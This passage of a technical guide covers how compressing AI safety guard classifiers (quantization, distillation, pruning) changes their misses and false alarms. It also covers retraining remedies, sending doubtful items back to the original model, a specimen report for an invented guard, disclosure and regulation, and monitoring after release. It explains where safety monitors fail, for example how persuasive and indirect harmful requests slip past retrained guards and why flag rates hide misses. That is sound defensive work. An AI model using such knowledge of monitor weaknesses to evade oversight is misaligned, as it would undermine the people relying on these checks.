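Pruning usually includes retraining, as it did for Meta's phone-sized Llama Guard. The mix of retraining data then determines the balance between the two errors, as it did for the pruned Qwen model.

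### Changing the distillation

A distilled guard's errors can come from how it was trained, and higher numerical precision won't fix those. If the student misses too much harmful content, the first thing to check is the weight given to harmful examples in training. In the study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, that weight changed the balance between misses and false alarms more than any other training choice.

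*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found in September 2026 that adding harmless examples that sound harmful, the obvious remedy for too many false alarms, can backfire. The study fine-tuned guards without making them smaller, so its results apply to distilled students only by analogy, but the training problem is the same. It started with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 450 harmful requests, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly. The table shows how the results changed with the training data. Each version's threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

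| Training data | False alarms on XSTest | Indirect harmful requests caught | Persuasive harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 0.4% | 24% | 8% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 11.2% | 98% | 58% |
| The same, with harmless prompts also in three wordings | 9.4% | 89% | 36% |
| The same, plus 1,350 hard harmless prompts from OR-Bench | 8.3% | 91% | 4% |
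| Third row plus harmless prompts with alarming words, and an anchoring penalty | 4.8% | 88% | 23% |

The OR-Bench prompts reduced the guard's false alarms by one point but removed almost all of its ability to catch persuasive attacks. The prompts are indirect, slightly alarming requests labeled "safe". Persuasive attacks use much the same style, so the guard came to treat that style as a sign of safety. The remedy is to include examples of every style under both labels.

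The anchoring penalty in the last row keeps harmless scores where the original guard put them. For each harmless training example, it adds to the usual loss

$$w\sum_k s_k \log\frac{s_k}{t_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the new guard's probability for verdict $k$, $t_k$ the original's and $w$ a weight. Harmful examples carry no such term, so their scores are free to rise. In distillation, the teacher would supply $t_k$. The method also preserves any false alarms that the teacher already makes, so it suits a student that is worse than its teacher on harmless text.

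The extra harmless prompts and the penalty together cut the false-alarm rate from 9.4% to 4.8%. With the extra prompts but no penalty, the rate was 6.8%, so the penalty accounts for less than half of the improvement. The drop from 6.8% to 4.8% is about five of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, well within the margin of error. The lower false-alarm rate came with a drop in the share of persuasive requests caught, from 36% to 23%.

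The same recipe worked better on Llama Guard 3. False alarms fell from 29.6% to 13.3%, and the average catch rate on 24 outside benchmarks rose from 44.0% to 47.5%, so the loss on persuasive requests may be specific to Qwen3Guard. Both retrained guards still raised far more false alarms on XSTest than the untouched originals did. Overcorrection shows up on persuasive and indirect attacks, so a deployer should test a retrained student on those as well as on blunt ones.

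### Sending doubtful items to the original

The last remedy is to keep the original model and use it only when the compressed model's result is uncertain. This can repair damage that no threshold can. In the earlier case where only harmful scores fell by 0.3, suppose every harmful prompt lost exactly that much. The compressed guard allows prompts that score below 2.0 and sends the rest to the original, which applies its own threshold of 2.326. Any harmful prompt that the original would flag still scores at least 2.026 on the compressed guard, so it reaches the second check. The system catches 75% of harmful prompts with 1% false alarms, as before compression, and the original has to process only 2.3% of harmless prompts.

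Real scores also scatter, so the cut-off has to be lower and more traffic goes to the original. To find the cut-off, the team scores harmful items with both models and picks a value that sends the original nearly everything it would flag. Anthropic used a similar method for the first stage of a two-stage system that blocks attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks, which was workable because the first stage doesn't block anything.

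In the first version of that system, the first-stage classifier was about a third the size of the second-stage one. It read all traffic and passed on about 10%. The single classifier that the system replaced used 5.4 times as much compute, though a newer, better-optimised second stage accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The version Anthropic tested on live traffic in December 2025 used a probe as its first stage. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score was a weighted average of the probe's score and the second-stage classifier's.

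| System | Cost, relative to the previous generation | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Going from one classifier to two in sequence barely changed the refusals or the weaknesses found. The evidence on refusals is strong because it comes from real traffic. The evidence on misses is weaker because the last figure is based on one weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and 1.7 would be expected at the rate in the row above. Also, neither first stage was a compressed copy of the second. A probe and a classifier make fairly different mistakes, which helped when Anthropic averaged their scores, but a compressed guard makes mostly the same mistakes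 as its original. Sending items back to the original can therefore at best restore the original's error rates.

Deciding which items are doubtful is the hard part. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (Kotla and Gomez, 2026) compared four image classifiers with their 8-bit versions on mammograms. The 8-bit ResNet-50 was right on 30% of the images where its output probabilities differed a lot from the original's, and on 71% of the others. With only two labels, malignant and benign, a large difference nearly always means that the two versions gave opposite answers, so one of them was right. The original was right in about 70% to 77% of these disagreements for three classifiers but only about half for the fourth, so deferring to the original is usually, but not always, sensible.

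Comparing the two models' outputs requires running both on every item, which removes the saving from compression. A system in live use therefore has to rely on the compressed model's own confidence, which identifies unreliable outputs less well than disagreement between the models does. Kotla and Gomez used each signal to select the least reliable quarter of images, then compared accuracy on those images with accuracy on the rest. The gap was 15 to 19 points with confidence and 21 to 31 points with disagreement.

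Confident mistakes never reach the original model. To find them, the team can run both models on a small random sample of passed items and count how often the original would have flagged one. The deployer also has to keep the original loaded. On a phone that defeats the purpose of compression, but in a data centre one copy of the original can serve many compressed models.

### Choosing a remedy, or keeping the original

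The results of the test after the threshold has moved point to the next step:

| Result at the new threshold | Next step |
|---|---|
| Both errors within tolerance | Deploy with the new threshold |
| Too many misses after quantization | Use more bits, then protect the most sensitive layers |
| Too many misses or false alarms after distillation or pruning | Change the retraining data and its weights, then consider anchoring |
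| Errors mostly close to the threshold, and the original can stay online | Send doubtful items to the original |
| A chat model refuses less but has no score | Use more bits, then retrain on the original's answers and measure over-refusal |

Every attempt produces a new model, which needs a new threshold and a new test. The more versions a team tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. If five versions all exceed the tolerance and each independently has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The team should therefore compare versions on one set of items and save another set for a single final test of the chosen version.

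The original model should stay in use if the compressed model fails the final test for either type of error, or if its misses exceed the tolerance in the most dangerous category, even if its average is good. The original should also stay if there are too few harmful items to run the test.

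## Reporting the result and rechecking after release

Whoever approves a compressed guard needs to know exactly which system the team tested and how it scored, and the team can report both on one page.

### A specimen report

The guard SampleGuard and all figures in its report are invented. The first table identifies the system and records who approved it.

| SampleGuard 8B (invented) | |
|---|---|
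| Use | Labels users' prompts before a chat model answers |
| Original model | Version 2.1, 16-bit weights |
| Compressed model | Version 2.1-w4, with the hash of the weight file |
| Compression | GPTQ, 4-bit weights in groups of 128, 16-bit activations |
| Calibration data | 512 ordinary chat prompts, none of them in the test set |
| Serving software and chip | vLLM 0.15.0 on an NVIDIA L4, with the same prompt template for both models |
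| Threshold | 0.62 before, 0.57 after, re-set on 10,000 separate harmless prompts |
| Repeat run of the original | 6 of 13,000 decisions changed |
| Item-level outputs | Both models' scores for every item, in a linked file |
| Remaining risk | About 11 more missed prompts a day, possibly 17, if 1,000 a day are harmful |
| Accepted by | Name of the head of trust and safety, 20 November 2026 |

The second gives the results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

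| | Misses (3,000 harmful items) | False alarms (10,000 harmless items) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, declared before the test | +2 points | +0.25 points |
| Original, threshold 0.62 | 10.0% (9.1 to 10.9) | 1.00% (0.84 to 1.16) |
| Compressed, threshold 0.62 | 13.4% | 0.61% |
| Compressed, threshold 0.57 | 11.1% (10.2 to 12.0) | 1.04% (0.87 to 1.21) |
| Items that became wrong / became right | 84 / 51 | 31 / 27 |
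| Change in points | +1.1 (+0.5 to +1.7) | +0.04 (−0.09 to +0.17) |
| Worst language | Hindi, +2.8 (+1.1 to +4.5), tolerance 5 | German, +0.4 (0.0 to +0.8), tolerance 1 |
| Worst category | Self-harm, +2.5 (+0.6 to +4.4), tolerance 5 | Does not apply |

The flips and changes are differences between the original model and the compressed model at its new threshold. The hash is a short code computed from the weight file. It changes if anything in the file changes, so anyone can check that the file in use is the one the team tested.

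At the old threshold, the compressed guard would exceed the tolerance for misses. Thresholds often sit in a separate configuration file, so someone could install the new weights and forget to update the threshold. The row for the old threshold shows the effect of that mistake.

The guard passes every test, but its misses in Hindi almost certainly rose. The person who signs off should know that they are accepting weaker protection for Hindi speakers. It also helps if a second person, with no stake in the savings, checks the decision. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for developers of the most capable models, divides responsibility in a similar way. One manager is responsible for a risk, and another, who is not responsible for research or products, monitors how the company handles it.

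The linked file lets outsiders recalculate everything in the second table. It can leave out the prompts, which attackers could study, and list only each item's number, class, language, category and two scores. Some software doesn't provide the scores. For example, Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the Llama Guard models that Inan and colleagues introduced returns only a verdict, so a team using it has to get the scores directly from the model.

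### What publishers disclose now

Four publications about compressed guards show how much of this information is public: the paper by Fedorov and colleagues on Meta's phone-sized guard, Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, Red Hat's card for its 8-bit integer version of that model, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, which describes a copy NVIDIA hosts.

| Publication | Recall or misses | False alarms | Compared with |
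|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's phone-sized guard | F1 only | Yes, by language | A separately trained 16-bit guard |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | Recall | Yes | The previous generation of guards |
| Red Hat's 8-bit version | Recall and F1 | No | The same guard before quantization |
| NVIDIA's hosted copy | Repeats Meta's table | Repeats Meta's table | The previous generation of guards |

Meta's Llama Guard 4 card comes closest to giving both error rates. In English, the guard catches 69% of harmful responses and flags 11% of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it catches 43% and flags 3% on average, but Meta doesn't give figures for each language. Compared with Llama Guard 3, recall in those languages is 2 points lower, false alarms are 1 point lower and F1 is unchanged. These figures don't measure the effect of pruning, because the card doesn't report results for an unpruned version of the guard.

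Of the four, Red Hat documents its quantization recipe best. Its model card includes the full script, the name of the calibration dataset and the number of samples (512). None of the three model cards gives a tolerance, an interval or item-level results, which fits what Singh's audit found for compressed models in general.

It can also be unclear whether the tested version is the one in use. NVIDIA lists five generations of its chips as compatible and names one as the test hardware. But it doesn't give the numerical precision of the copy it hosts, so a customer can't tell whether Meta's figures apply to that copy.

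*Llama-Guard-3-1B-GGUF-INT8 (Optimized for Android)*, the model card for a third party's 8-bit conversion, unusually gives false alarms as the reason for choosing a format. It puts the 4-bit guard's false-alarm rate in German at up to about 14.5%, while Fedorov and colleagues reported 13.5%.

The same question about versions applies to Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as the same model with classifiers on top. The refusal rates given earlier from that system card therefore probably describe the model without classifiers. For the previous pair, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* states that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for the model's own behaviour, provided both products run it at the same precision, but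 it can't be used to determine the classifiers' error rates. In its summary of Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic writes that they cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but this comparison doesn't include a rate.

### What the rules require

The European code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't mention quantization or pruning, and none of them explicitly requires a new test after compression. Under the code, developers must update their safety report when a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish a new risk assessment before release. The code leaves developers to judge whether compression counts as a material change. It also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the model's benchmark scores are no higher. Compression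 could help a model meet this condition even if its refusals had weakened. Another condition is that there are no differences that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, but a developer who has never measured refusals may not foresee any.

The two state laws require a public report before the release of a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, which is a model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Under the text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Neither law requires the report to include error rates. Both call for large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but neither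 makes a particular standard compulsory. California's reporting duty is already in effect, according to the National Law Review, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Most guards fall outside all three texts. The code's safety chapter covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains. Developers can also show compliance with the EU AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York exempts companies that only use or host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier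 version of the New York law that counted models distilled from frontier models as frontier models. The final text dropped that provision and uses computing power alone, so a small student model may fall outside the law even if its teacher is covered.

### Which changes call for a new test

After release, a team can check small changes by replaying the stored test items through the new set-up and counting changed decisions. In the specimen, restarting the original changed 6 of 13,000 decisions. If a software update changes about as many decisions in the compressed guard, the old report still holds, but if it changes 60, the team needs to repeat the full test.

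| Event | Reason for concern | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New bit width, or the same recipe with new sample text | The weights are different | Full test and new threshold |
| New version of the serving software | Bug fixes and new arithmetic can change outputs | Replay |
| New type of chip | Sums come out slightly differently | Replay |
| New prompt template or system prompt | The model reads different text | Full test |
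| Fine-tuning on a quantized model | Training moves scores more than rounding usually does | Full test, including every probe on the model |

A version number alone may not identify the software. Red Hat ran its tests on version 0.15.0 of vLLM, a program for serving models, with added bug fixes that Red Hat expects only in later versions. A deployer who installs the standard 0.15.0 release is not running the software that produced the published figures.

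The software that runs a model can also affect how people compress it. In *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4*, tengsnake reports leaving the output layer of a 4-bit version of Llama Guard 4 at 16 bits because of a problem loading the model in vLLM. That layer produces the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", so rounding it later could shift the guard's scores.

New chips are probably the least worrying event in the table, since Shire and Kim found almost no change in a probe's false alarms between two types of chip. Fine-tuning is the most worrying. A team that trains add-on matrices on a 4-bit model may later attach them to the 16-bit weights, or merge them and round the result again, and each combination needs its own test.

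### Why a steady flag rate proves little

The easiest thing to watch in live traffic is the share of prompts that the guard flags. If a share $\pi$ of traffic is harmful, $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

When harm is rare, the second term dominates. The table applies the formula to the example guard at a million prompts a day, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1.04%.

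| | Harmful prompts | Miss rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1,000 | 11.1% | 889 | 10,390 | 1.13% |
| Miss rate doubles | 1,000 | 22.2% | 778 | 10,390 | 1.12% |
| Guard catches no harm at all | 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 10,390 | 1.04% |
| Twice as much harm, half as well caught | 2,000 | 55.6% | 888 | 10,379 | 1.13% |

Doubling the miss rate removes 111 flags a day, about as much as the daily total varies by chance. In the last row, the number of harmful prompts that get through rises from 111 to 1,112 while the flag rate stays the same. Reading every flagged prompt wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the share that is harmful also stays the same.

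Published flag rates also don't measure how much harm gets through. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* estimates that Fable 5 hands roughly 5% of ordinary queries to an older model, which indicates only how often users can expect an interruption.

### Comparing live decisions with the original

A better check is to run the original model on a random sample of the prompts that the compressed guard passed. For the specimen, a 1% sample is about 9,900 prompts a day, and the original would flag about 27 of them. If that number jumps to 60 and stays there, either the system or its traffic has changed, and the team should investigate.

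This is a slow way to measure misses, though, because only about one in a hundred of those disagreements would be a harmful prompt. The sample would include a newly missed harmful prompt about every four days. The team can find misses faster by also sampling heavily just below the threshold, where most flips occur. It then has to give each of those prompts less weight when it estimates totals.

The comparison also can't find harm that both models miss. In the specimen's test, that was 249 of the compressed guard's 333 misses.

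### A private set of harmful items

To measure the miss rate directly, the team needs human-labelled harmful items that are kept out of all training, distillation and calibration data. It should send them through the live service, mixed with ordinary traffic, because a separate copy may run on different software and an 8-bit model's answers can depend on the other inputs in the batch.

Part of the set should stay fixed. An unchanged guard should give the same verdicts on it every week, apart from the few that change after a restart, so any larger difference means something in the system has changed. The rest should be replaced each month and include recent attacks. With 500 new items, the 90% interval around an 11% miss rate is about 2.3 points either way, so a rise to 16% would usually show up within a month, but a rise to 13% could take several.

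If misses rise on the new items but not on the fixed ones, the harmful prompts have probably changed rather than the guard. Running the uncompressed guard on the new items shows whether going back to it would help. If it misses just as many, compression isn't the cause, and the guard needs new training data.
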